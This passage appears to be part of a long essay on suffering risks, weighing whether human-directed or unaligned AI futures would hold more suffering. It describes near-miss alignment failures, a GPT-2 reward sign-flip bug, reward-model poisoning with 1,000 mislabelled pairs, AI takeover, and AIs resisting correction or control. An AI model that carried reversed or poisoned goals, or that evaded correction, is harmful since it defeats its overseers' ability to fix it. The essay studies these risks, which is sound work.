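An unaligned AI that simulates a planet to learn something can stop once it has the answer, but people might keep a simulation running because they enjoy it or think the world inside it is worth having. Tomasik's examples are simulated nature run for its beauty and simulated animals kept as pets. Shiller describes "simulants", digital minds that spend their lives in a virtual world while people watch them for entertainment or study their societies. They would run day and night and have nearly all the traits on Shiller's list. Shiller considers them highly speculative because they meet no obvious need, but thinks they could become the largest group of all.

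Some of these worlds would contain suffering because their makers wanted them to be accurate. A simulation of medieval Europe would have to include plague and famine, and a realistic savannah would need predators. A coarse model that leaves out individual creatures would not satisfy someone who wanted the creatures to exist. Tomasik adds that human descendants would tend to simulate beings similar to themselves, which makes it more likely that those beings could suffer. He was comparing humans with aliens, but the same reasoning applies to an AI whose interests are remote from human life.

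However, many human purposes need only the appearance of suffering. An actor can play a grieving father without having lost a child, and a program could control a wounded soldier in a war game without feeling pain. Most players would presumably be satisfied with this, or even prefer it. But people who value authenticity would regard a world of actors as fake. If their descendants had the resources of whole stars, a small number of them could run many worlds where the suffering was real, unless others prevented it.

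Spreading biological wildlife raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. In a 1994 book that Tomasik quotes, Marshall Savage urged humanity to grow forests on sterile worlds and called it a crime to refuse. Forests would bring animals, most of which die soon after birth. An unaligned AI would have no reason to spread wildlife for its beauty. Few planets are suitable, and turning one into a habitat may take thousands of years, whereas a civilization could build computers from almost any planet. Simulated animals could therefore greatly outnumber living ones.

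### Tomasik's 70% estimate

Tomasik is roughly 70% confident that human colonization of space would increase total suffering. His estimate excludes any happiness that colonization would create, and any bargain in which people who want to colonize space agree to take precautions against suffering.

He reached it by asking how colonization could reduce suffering and whether each way had a harmful counterpart. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and life elsewhere may consist mostly of bacteria. If explorers did find animals, environmentalists might insist on leaving them alone. The harmful counterpart is spreading life from Earth, which would be easier because a capsule of microbes is simpler to send than a mission that can manage an ecosystem. Earth's animals are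 also already known to suffer. Humans might persuade aliens to run kinder simulations, but humans might also run cruel ones themselves.

His most general reason is that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured more could run far more computation than all the brains on that planet. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a civilization that used a thousandth of the sun's output would have about two million times as much energy as reaches Earth. If it spent this energy on minds, total suffering would rise unless those minds suffered about two million times less per unit of energy than life on Earth does.

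Some people think humanity should expand anyway, because later generations will know more and can stop if expansion turns out to be a mistake. Tomasik replies that this assumes those generations would do the right thing. Many of the uses people already suggest for great power would create more minds, and he expects those who want more life to keep winning against those who want less suffering.

The energy argument is strong, but it also applies to an unaligned AI, which would capture the output of stars too. Only some of Tomasik's reasons are specific to human direction: the wish to multiply minds, the love of nature and the tendency to simulate beings like ourselves. He weighs these against human compassion. He thinks a paperclip maximizer would presumably be less humane than an AI with human values, so that some unaligned AIs would cause significantly more suffering than a friendly one,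 though others would cause less.

### Flawed values and the moral circle

Besides preserving today's cruelties, an AI aligned with flawed values could create more suffering. Leighton and Veldran suggest that it might pursue goals such as economic output or population while neglecting the suffering this causes, or replicate lives that contain severe, chronic suffering.

An AI could create many lives that include severe pain by following ordinary human preferences. Many people with chronic pain value their lives, and many parents would have a child even if they knew the child might develop such pain. Suppose an AI respects these attitudes and creates 10^15 lives much like the ones people live now. If one life in a hundred includes years of severe pain, 10^13 people endure it. Most people might call this future a triumph, though few of them would have chosen the pain if they had known how to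 remove it.

Leighton and Veldran list what could go wrong but do not estimate how likely each scenario is. They also assume that humans have lost control of the AI and cannot correct its values later. The same harms could occur under human control if the people in charge saw nothing to correct.

Some animal advocates conclude from this that widening the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, may do more for the long-term future than research on making AI follow human intentions. They think people will probably come to care a great deal about elephants and chimpanzees, but may never care much about small or strange minds that look nothing like an animal. Powerful groups have used weaker beings for labour, experiments and amusement throughout history, and these advocates see little reason to expect this to stop in space. Sadism, revenge and tyranny would add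 to the suffering, but the argument assumes only that owners would give up very little to spare a mind they do not recognize as one.

A narrow moral circle removes much of the advantage that human compassion was expected to give the human-directed future. It does not by itself make that future worse, because an unaligned AI would give up nothing to prevent suffering. But if people also create far more minds than an unaligned AI would, the remaining advantage may be too small to offset the suffering of the additional minds.

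### Whether people would become kinder

Defenders of human direction reply that values improve. Slavery was once legal across much of the world and now no country permits it, and many countries have animal cruelty laws, which hardly existed two centuries ago. A civilization that lasts for millions of years would have plenty of time to improve its values further. But Caviola observes that humanity has been slow to widen its moral circle. The number of farmed animals also grew enormously over the same two centuries, so concern for a group and harm to it can increase together. And if people give a powerful AI their present values, the remaining time may not help.

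People already disagree about whether AI belongs in the moral circle. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule is limited to extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts model testing and research. Many animal cruelty laws similarly forbid tormenting a hen for fun but allow standard farming. The ban is a sign of widening concern, but it would not cover most of the suffering that pessimists predict, because that suffering would have a purpose.

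Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, wrote in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before the ban, that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He argued that an AI trained to think it might be conscious, and so might have rights, could be impossible to control. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable welfare measures. If he is right that AIs feel nothing, ignoring their welfare harms none of them. But his argument about control would apply equally to AIs that did feel something, so it gives people a reason to keep concern for AIs out of training whether or not AIs can feel. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents likewise noted that monitoring and shutdown procedures could harm digital minds, and that protecting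 those minds could make them harder to control.

Another reply is that treating others well takes a smaller share of people's income as they get richer. Suppose a family spends a tenth of its income on food, and humane farming would raise its food bill by 20%. The extra cost is 2% of its income, which the family may well notice. If the family becomes a thousand times richer and buys the same food, the extra cost falls to 0.002%. People with the resources of a star could treat every worker well and would barely notice the expense.

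Wealth makes people more willing to avoid suffering if they get richer faster than they add minds. But if they spend everything on running as many minds as possible, and painless minds cost 20% more than minds that can suffer, choosing the painless design means running a sixth fewer minds, however rich they are. Someone who wanted above all to fill the universe with life would therefore still have a reason to choose minds that can suffer. Most people want other things too, so wealth would probably make them kinder on average, but the people who create the most minds may be the least typical.

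Better design might remove the need for a sacrifice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed the possibility of minds that have conscious experiences but never feel good or bad. If such minds could do the work, people could create as many as they liked without causing any suffering. As with the painless mining robots, human compassion would make a difference only where such minds cost slightly more to run. Compassion would make the least difference in worlds that people want to be authentic, because removing the pain would also remove part of what the customer asked for.

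AI could also help people think about what they value. Tomasik imagines an idealized process in which people consider every moral argument with help from much cleverer minds. They could even experience extreme suffering briefly, under controlled conditions, to judge how bad it is compared with other things. If reducing suffering were the most compelling priority, people would then see this. He thinks such a process is unlikely, because those who gain power usually do so by overriding others rather than consulting them. Even a sincere attempt might leave people with different values. And an AI that simply serves its user could help the user excuse their values instead of questioning them, if the user wanted that.

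Reflection might still bring one benefit that an unaligned AI would not provide. Tomasik gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough thought, he would conclude that ordinary physical processes across much of the universe contain suffering. If people reached that conclusion and found they could redesign some of those processes without giving up much else they valued, he expects most of them would agree to do it. A paperclip maximizer that made the same discovery would have no reason to change anything.

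## The case that a slightly misaligned AI would be worst

Some suffering-focused writers think suffering might peak somewhere between an AI that is completely indifferent to human values and one that is fully aligned with them. A paperclip maximizer has little use for minds like ours. A fully aligned AI might create a great many of them, but it would also try to give them the lives people intended. An almost-aligned AI could create these minds but fail to look after them.

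A "near miss" here means that alignment almost succeeds. Tomasik sets out the idea in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. As developers move an AI's goals away from paperclips and towards what people care about, full success becomes more likely, but so does an AI that gets human values almost right.

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) gives a reason to expect near misses to be worse than paperclip maximizers. A paperclip maximizer would cause suffering only as a by-product, which it would limit to save material for paperclips. In a near miss, the suffering minds may be the product itself, and the AI would then make as many as possible. If a paperclip maximizer spends a millionth of its resources on minds and all of them suffer, while a near-miss AI spends nearly everything on minds and 1% of them suffer, the near miss contains about 10,000 times as much suffering.

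The contrast is weaker for an AI that is easy to satisfy, like the one that wants only ten paperclips. Gloor expects such an AI to have much more room for simulations, because running them would take almost no resources away from its goal.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik illustrates near misses with two scenarios. In SignFlip, people give an AI a perfect description of human values, V, and tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray or a programming mistake then reverses one sign, so the AI maximizes −V and tries to bring about whatever people consider most terrible. A more precise description of human values lets the AI find their opposite more precisely. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix the error caused by a cosmic ray, and independent teams could check each other's work for a misplaced minus sign.

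The MisconfiguredMinds scenario involves a subtler mistake. People ask their AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it builds abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI would presumably understand that its makers wanted something else, but it would still pursue the goal it had. Gloor calls much the same case "miserable creatures". He adds a variant in which the AI cares about minds in the right way but acts in harmful ways that nobody predicted, because its picture of the world or its method of making decisions is faulty.

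The suffering in MisconfiguredMinds would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the minds would be depressed by accident, whereas the flipped AI would design each mind to suffer as much as possible. But MisconfiguredMinds seems more likely, since many different mistakes could lead to it.

Both scenarios complicate the case for widening the moral circle. If people persuade everyone to care about insects and the sign of the AI's goal then flips, the AI will torment insects as well as humans. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals could add suffering because animals may take less computation to simulate. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude neuron count, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. Anyone who values a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human would then think it worse for the AI to simulate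 cows than humans.

Tomasik also gives everyday examples of good intentions backfiring. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, so hunters trap birds to sell for release and then catch them again. Nobody would trap birds for this purpose if people were indifferent to animals. But Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes, so the example shows that near misses happen, but not that their harm usually outweighs the good.

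### The one-in-a-million calculation

The universe contains few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so a paperclip maximizer that became a minimizer could destroy only a few. The universe also seems to contain little suffering compared with what an AI could create. An AI that tries to minimize suffering can therefore remove only the small amount that would otherwise exist, but if its goal were reversed, it could add an enormous amount.

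Tomasik puts illustrative numbers on this. Let 1 stand for the most suffering the future could contain, and suppose that by default it will contain 10⁻⁶, or a millionth of that. Now give the AI a concern for suffering. If this works, the suffering falls to zero. If the sign flips, which happens with probability *p*, the suffering rises to 1. The expected amounts are

without the concern: 10⁻⁶

with the concern: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

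Concern for suffering therefore does more harm than good if *p* is greater than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether such concern is harmful overall. He suspects it is quite beneficial among people who might research such problems, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

The threshold depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the default suffering, *f* the fraction of it that the AI removes when all goes well, and *m* the fraction of the maximum that a flipped AI achieves. For small numbers, the two options tie when *p* is about *f* × *d* / *m*. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

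| Assumption | Sign-flip probability at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The AI's concern removes only a tenth of default suffering | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The default future contains 1,000 times as much suffering | 1 in 1,000 |
| A flipped AI achieves only a thousandth of the maximum | 1 in 1,000 |
| People catch and reverse 999 of every 1,000 flips | 1 in 1,000 |

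Nobody knows the right figure for any row, and a person could reach either answer by choosing assumptions that all seem reasonable.

Tomasik's version also assumes that a flip would do no harm if the AI lacked this concern. That is roughly true of a paperclip maximizer, but not of an AI with ordinary human values, because most people already regard mass torture as about the worst possible outcome. Suppose that flipping such an AI would produce 99.9% of the maximum suffering even without this concern. Adding an explicit concern for suffering then makes the flipped outcome only slightly worse, and the threshold rises to about one in a thousand. So the calculation counts more against giving an AI human values than against adding compassion to an AI that already has them.

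### How a goal could come out reversed

A sign error of this kind happened at OpenAI in an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training the model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. People compared possible continuations, and a second model, called a reward model, learned from their choices to give each continuation a score *r*. GPT-2 then learned to maximize

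*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a piece of text, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could get high scores by producing gibberish.

A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. GPT-2 learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to halt production,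 would have let any rater stop the training.

The bug shows that a mistake can reverse a system's goal and leave its competence intact, but not that a reversed goal could survive in a powerful AI. Anyone who read a few samples would have spotted the error, and GPT-2 could neither hide it nor resist correction. The output was also far from the worst outcome by human values, because the reward captured only how people rated short passages of text. One incident is also a poor basis for estimating how often such errors occur, since a reversed sign that merely stops a model from learning is unlikely to become widely known.

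Bad training data can have a similar effect without any reversed sign. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two reward models already trained on 26 million comparisons and trained them further on just 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful medical or financial advice was marked as better. One of the models had previously preferred sound advice in every test pair. It then preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs from seven other areas, such as law and home safety, after the medical training, and in 97% after the financial training. Its overall score on a standard test fell by only about five points, so a developer who looked only at that score might have missed the change.

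The reversal was much weaker on broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model preferred the harmful answer to these questions in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. A fairly small amount of bad data can therefore reverse many of a model's preferences at once, but Puri and Prakash did not produce anything close to −V.

An AI that learned human values by watching people might reverse them without a bug or bad data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. They then define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. It follows that

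(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

and both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour. Someone who eats chocolate every day may love it and be good at getting what they want, or hate it and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. Watching for longer won't settle the matter. Preferring the simpler explanation won't either, because the reversed description is about as simple as the original.

The AI needs an assumption about human rationality that it cannot get from behaviour alone. Assuming that people tend to get what they want more often than chance is enough to rule out a complete reversal, and any sensible developer would build this in. Smaller mistakes are harder to rule out, because people sometimes act against their own interests. An AI that mistook a gambler's habit for a considered preference might create a world of compulsive gamblers, which would be closer to MisconfiguredMinds than to SignFlip.

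### Near-miss risk and alignment effort

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. He supposes that with no alignment research, AI would have goals like making paperclips, and there would be almost no risk of a near miss. With perfect research the risk would be zero, and it would be highest somewhere between these extremes.

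The curve has this shape because a near miss requires two things: the AI's goals must concern minds like ours, and they must be wrong in a harmful way. Say that with little research there is a 1% chance of the first and, given that, a 90% chance of the second. The near-miss risk is 0.9%. More research might change these figures to 50% and 40%, which gives a risk of 20%. Excellent research might change them to 99% and 1%, which brings the risk back down to about 1%. (These numbers are invented, and the curve could peak almost anywhere.)

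Which side of the peak we are on depends on what goals an AI would have if alignment research stopped now. If its goals would have nothing to do with people, more research might at first raise the risk. If its goals would involve human concepts anyway, because developers train AI on human writing and human ratings, we may already be past the peak, and more research would mostly correct mistakes. As alignment methods improve, it would also help to track failures in which an AI tries to serve people's welfare but has a distorted idea of it. If these make up a growing share of all failures, that would suggest the risk is still rising. If their total number falls, and keeps falling as AIs become more capable, that would suggest the risk is falling.

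Different kinds of research can also move the risk in different directions, which a single measure of "alignment effort" hides. Work that teaches an AI to care about everything people value raises the chance that its goals will concern minds, whereas work on detecting reversed goals lowers the chance of a harmful error without giving the AI any new goals.

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a similar pattern that doesn't depend on a focus on suffering. A developer would be reluctant to release a plainly misaligned AI. Better alignment might make the AI safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it, but still too dangerous for society to benefit. The report calls this a "dangerous valley". If it exists, partial alignment would make near misses more likely both to arise and to be released.

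### Replies to the near-miss argument

Tomasik does not conclude that near misses would cause the most suffering overall. His curve shows only near-miss risk and leaves out the suffering that a paperclip maximizer or a fully aligned AI would cause.

A near-miss AI might get enough right to avoid the worst agony. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might avoid creating creatures that predators eat alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate them whenever doing so was useful. If the near-miss future contains 10²⁴ depressed minds and the paperclip future contains 10¹⁸ minds in agony, someone would consider the near miss worse only if they thought a million cases of depression were worse than one case of agony. This argument does not apply to SignFlip, because the flipped AI is trying to produce agony.

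A near-miss AI might also create fewer minds that can feel. If it misunderstood sentience, it could fill planets with smiling dolls or with programs that report joy but experience nothing. People would consider that a terrible waste, but it might contain less suffering than a human-directed future full of real minds. Gloor's argument about products works only if the AI's mistake leaves the minds conscious and makes their lives bad, and many mistakes would produce no conscious minds.

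People who keep control can also correct errors. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early general-purpose AI prioritize building and testing safeguards that let them change course if they find they have made or released a misaligned model. If the first thousand minds an AI created were depressed, its operators could stop it before it created any more. A sign error would be even easier to notice, at least in a system still weak when the error appeared.

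This reply is strong for mistakes that show up early, but weaker if the error appears after the AI has gained control or if nobody can see it. Operators might accept the minds' reports of happiness even though the AI had designed them to give those reports. Gloor lists as an open question whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. Corrigibility would clearly help with accidental errors, but the people making the corrections would have to recognize the suffering and want to end it.

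Tomasik thinks SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it might be bad enough to make near misses the worst category even if those scenarios are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion. The case that near misses are worst therefore depends either on a tiny chance of an extreme outcome or on a more likely outcome that may not be worse than the alternatives.

### Keeping an AI's goals away from the worst outcomes

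Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes a way to guard against the extreme cases. He defines a hyperexistential risk as one whose outcome is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Developers should choose a design that would need many changes, not just one, to become an AI that causes such an outcome. An AI that maximizes V fails this test because it is a single minus sign away from one that maximizes −V. (A precise description of what people most fear would also tell anyone who wanted to threaten the AI what to threaten it with.)

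Adding a decoy to the AI's goal would not fix this. The goal would become U = V + W, where W makes the worst possible event the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky explains that the AI would realize such papers could become a danger only because its own goal included them, so it would delete W when it designed its successor. The decoy would also be useless if an error reversed V and left W alone.

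He considers a more elaborate decoy but prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI's goals. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. People labelling examples for it would give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's goal would then not point it towards the worst outcomes, because it would have no description of them.

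Limiting the AI in this way protects against both of Tomasik's scenarios. Goals that describe what the future should contain are less robust:

| The AI's goal | If the sign flips | If its idea of a happy mind is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More happiness and less suffering | As much torment as possible | Vast numbers of ill minds |
| Less suffering only | As much torment as possible | Few minds, because the goal does not call for any |
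| More happiness only | As little happiness as possible, with no aim of causing suffering | Vast numbers of ill minds |
| Limited tasks that operators approve | No aim that people consider worse than death | Few minds, unless a task requires them |

Yudkowsky grants that almost any powerful machine is close to a disastrous one. A calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. For ordinary extinction, this may be the best anyone can do, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a few changes away from one that would destroy it. Far fewer possible AIs would produce the worst outcomes, so designers have a better chance of staying far away from them. This also suggests that an AI is unlikely to produce those outcomes by accident, which is a reason to doubt that SignFlip contributes much to expected suffering. Yudkowsky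 answers that the outcomes are bad enough to justify avoiding even a very small probability of them.

As another safeguard, Gloor suggests giving the AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that would take over if its main goal failed certain safety checks. The difficulty is choosing checks that people with different values would accept and that would trigger at the right time.

Separation has drawbacks for people who want to reduce suffering. An AI that treats death and torture as equally "bad" has no reason to prefer a quick death to a long torment when it cannot prevent both. It would also not look for suffering its operators had overlooked, such as in subroutines. Yudkowsky offers the advice for early AI systems, and if people later want an AI to shape the whole future according to their values, they will have to describe those values to it, and the danger of a near miss will return.

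## Attempts to add up the suffering, and the case for leaving the sign open

The mechanisms work in opposite directions, so judging which future would contain more suffering requires weighing them against each other. Tomasik tries to do this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* by giving each mechanism a number in arbitrary units, once for a typical rogue AI and once for a "human-inspired" AI, which corresponds roughly to the human-directed future. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented. He calls the numbers made up and doesn't total them, so the sums in the bottom row are not his.

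| Source of suffering | Unaligned AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme or strange behaviour | −10 | no entry |
| Preserving wild nature | no entry | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | no entry | −3 |
| Simulations valued for their own sake | no entry | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | no entry | −15 |
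| Unforeseen ways to expand physics | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no entry | +50 |
| Sum (added to Tomasik's figures) | −210 | −228.2 |

By these figures, the human-directed future would contain about 9% more suffering than the unaligned one.

The physics entries cover the possibility that a very advanced civilization could enlarge the universe, make it last longer or fit far more computation into it. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible, but if it were, it would multiply the other entries. Tomasik gives the human-aligned future the smaller number because some people might object to, for example, re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos.

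Tomasik uses "extreme behaviour" to mean projects that people would consider crazy. For example, an AI might spend everything it has on studying physics, in case there is a button somewhere that would serve its goals astronomically better. Most such projects would cause little suffering, but one that needed astronomical numbers of painful simulations would cause a great deal. Tomasik puts a question mark after this entry and adds that people might run extreme computations too, and that theirs might contain more suffering than an AI's.

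The +50 stands for discoveries nobody can imagine yet, which people would use to reduce suffering. Tomasik warns that people might also respond to some discoveries worse than an unaligned AI would, for instance by creating more animal-like minds.

The mechanisms that people can describe today add up to −110 for the unaligned AI and −208.2 for the human-directed future, nearly twice as much. Guesses about new physics and unforeseen remedies add −100 for the unaligned AI and −20 for the human-directed future. The totals are close only because these guesses, for which nobody has evidence, offset most of that difference.

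### How little it takes to reverse the order

Small changes to Tomasik's figures are enough to change the verdict:

| Change | Unaligned AI | Human-directed future | Which contains more suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −210 | −228.2 | Human-directed |
| Halve the valued simulations | −210 | −178.2 | Unaligned |
| Drop the +50 | −210 | −278.2 | Human-directed |
| Make the unaligned AI's experiments a quarter worse | −230 | −228.2 | Unaligned |
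| Double both physics entries | −310 | −298.2 | Unaligned |
| Remove both physics entries | −110 | −158.2 | Human-directed |

The order reverses if the entry for valued simulations shrinks by just a fifth. Tomasik chose −100 because in some scenarios people run enormous numbers of these simulations, and some of them might be horrific. He does not expect most of them to contain intense suffering. A 1% chance of 10,000 units of suffering would produce this entry. Someone who thought the chance was 0.5% would write −50 and reach the opposite verdict.

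If every number in the first table could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the unaligned future would contain between 105 and 420 units of suffering, and the human-directed future between about 39 and 531. The second range contains all of the first. A factor of two is a small margin of error, because estimates of how many minds a civilization might create can differ by many orders of magnitude.

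The table leaves out near misses, which Tomasik discusses separately. If the attempt to build a human-directed future had a 1% chance of ending in a near miss with 10,000 units of suffering, that alone would add 100 units to the attempt's expected suffering.

### Minimizers and maximizers

Tomasik's figures assume that a typical unaligned AI wants as much as possible of something. A minimizer wants as little as possible of something, and his example is an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer. A bigger universe could contain more cancer, so this AI would rather shrink the universe, if it could. Tomasik suggests that its physics entry might be +50 instead of −100, on the assumption that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. If *m* is the share of unaligned AIs that are minimizers, the expected total for an unaligned AI is

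−20 − 80 − 10 − 100(1 − *m*) + 50*m* = −210 + 150*m*

If one in ten unaligned AIs is a minimizer, the unaligned future's total is −195, and if half are, it is −135. Minimizers therefore make the human-directed future look worse by comparison, and they can cancel one of the reversals above. Halving the valued simulations brings the human-directed total to −178.2, but the unaligned future contains less suffering than that if more than about 21% of unaligned AIs are minimizers.

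Tomasik guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers but doesn't know by how much. He thinks a sophisticated AI would plausibly have both kinds of goals, since combining pleasure and pain seems to work better than using either alone.

The formula changes only the physics entry, and the other entries might be no smaller for a minimizer. Tomasik expects almost any advanced AI to colonize space, if only to learn more or to verify that it had succeeded. A cancer minimizer might search the galaxy for tumours and simulate alien biology to work out where to look. Tomasik would still much prefer that a failed attempt at alignment produce a minimizer rather than a maximizer.

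### Published probabilities

Nobody appears to have published systematic estimates of the probability of an s-risk for any of these futures, and the closest figures measure other things. Tomasik's 70% is his confidence that colonization would increase suffering, without an estimate of how much. The 20% of Caviola and Saad's respondents who expected negative welfare were forecasting only ten years past the first digital mind. Gloor's 10% chance of an astronomical disaster is part of a hypothetical example.

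Any such probability would depend on what counts as an s-risk. Someone who includes Gloor's flawed paradise, where a small minority is miserable, may think s-risks fairly likely in any future that spreads through space. The estimate will be much lower for someone thinking of a galaxy devoted to torture, because many people would try to build a good future and hardly anyone would try to build a galaxy like that. People who put suffering first may also see little need for an exact figure, since even a small probability would lead them to act.

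Probabilities alone would not settle the comparison either, because the less likely s-risk could be far larger.

### Declining to give an answer

Tomasik concludes that the question needs much more research. DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He finds it unclear whether space colonization by humans would be better than colonization by a misaligned AI, and argues that people should suspend judgment about such comparisons.

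Suspending judgment is different from thinking that both answers are equally likely. DiGiovanni's earlier essay *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) describes imprecise probabilities, where a person represents a belief with the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows instead of a single number.

Suppose an unaligned future contains 100 units of suffering, and a human-directed future contains 50, plus another 1,000 if people's descendants simulate vast numbers of realistic historical worlds. If *p* is the probability that they do, the expected suffering under human direction is 50 + 1,000*p*, which equals the unaligned total when *p* is 5%. An estimate of 4% gives 90 units, which makes human direction better. But if the evidence allows anything from 1% to 20%, the expected suffering ranges from 60 to 250 units, so human direction is better on some reasonable estimates and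 worse on others.

DiGiovanni then applies the maximality rule, by which one option is preferable to another only if it does better under every probability in the set. In the example, neither option is preferable by this rule. Some options can still be compared when probabilities are imprecise. If the evidence supported only probabilities from 1% to 4%, human direction would be preferable, because it would contain 60 to 90 units, always fewer than 100.

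Considering the two futures exactly tied and suspending judgment lead to different responses to new evidence. Suppose a historian finds that societies lose some interest in re-enacting their past as they grow richer, and the range falls to between 0.9% and 18%. Someone who had considered the futures tied would now favour human direction, but someone who had suspended judgment would still have no verdict, because the range still includes values above and below 5%.

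DiGiovanni acknowledges that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range misrepresents the evidence less than a single number does.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The range could be wide because of what DiGiovanni calls unawareness, which means that people have not thought of many possible outcomes and can describe the rest only roughly. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and one that leaves people 1% of it. In DiGiovanni's illustration, one reasonable estimate gives the first case a weight of 80% and another 20%. This matters for suffering because people with 1% of the reachable universe could still create a great many minds.

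The outcomes people do think of may also be a biased sample. Tomasik's list has eight entries for the human-directed future and four for the unaligned one. Human-directed futures may have more ways to cause suffering, but it is also much easier to imagine what people would do with a galaxy of computers than what an unaligned AI would do. The list may therefore be missing more entries on the unaligned side, and nobody knows how large a correction to make.

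DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, disputes the common response that unknown effects cancel out because we have no idea which way they point. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing an effect's direction is no reason to think the two sides balance exactly, and that finding one new consideration should change what we expect of those we haven't found. Robi Rahman, a commenter, answered that this was good news, because people can use informative discoveries to improve their estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest several different updates and that the overall update is ambiguous. For example, someone who had considered only human compassion and then thought of the sadists in Tomasik's table might conclude that a human-directed future could hold other horrors they haven't thought of, or that they have now listed the obvious ones.

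DiGiovanni also works through an example about AI control, which is research on preventing AIs from doing harm even if they have bad goals. In one version, the research lowers the chance of a future run by a rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point, of one run by malevolent humans by 0.1 points, and of anything else by 0.9 points. Multiplying each change by the value of that future gives

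−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

so the research does good. If the future run by benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the sum is −0.0122 and the same research does harm. DiGiovanni says openly that he pulled the numbers out of thin air. He thinks nobody has grounds for choosing a range narrow enough to exclude either result.

Tomasik's values include happiness as well as suffering, but a calculation about suffering alone can also change sign. With his original totals, moving one percentage point of probability from the unaligned future to the human-directed one adds about 0.18 units of suffering. With the valued simulations halved, the same shift removes about 0.32 units.

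### Acting on a best guess

The AI researcher Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues that every decision is a kind of bet, including a decision to wait for more information. However uncertain donors are, they still have to either fund alignment research or spend the money elsewhere.

DiGiovanni replies that the donor can choose without believing that either option has better consequences overall, for example out of a duty to end an atrocity that is already happening. This is a reasonable answer for a donor who has other moral commitments, but it doesn't help one who wants only to minimize total suffering. That still doesn't show that such a donor's guess about total suffering is any good.

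Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* suggests, more pragmatically, that people might as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right, nobody has a good reason to choose one action over another. But this assumption doesn't show which action is better.

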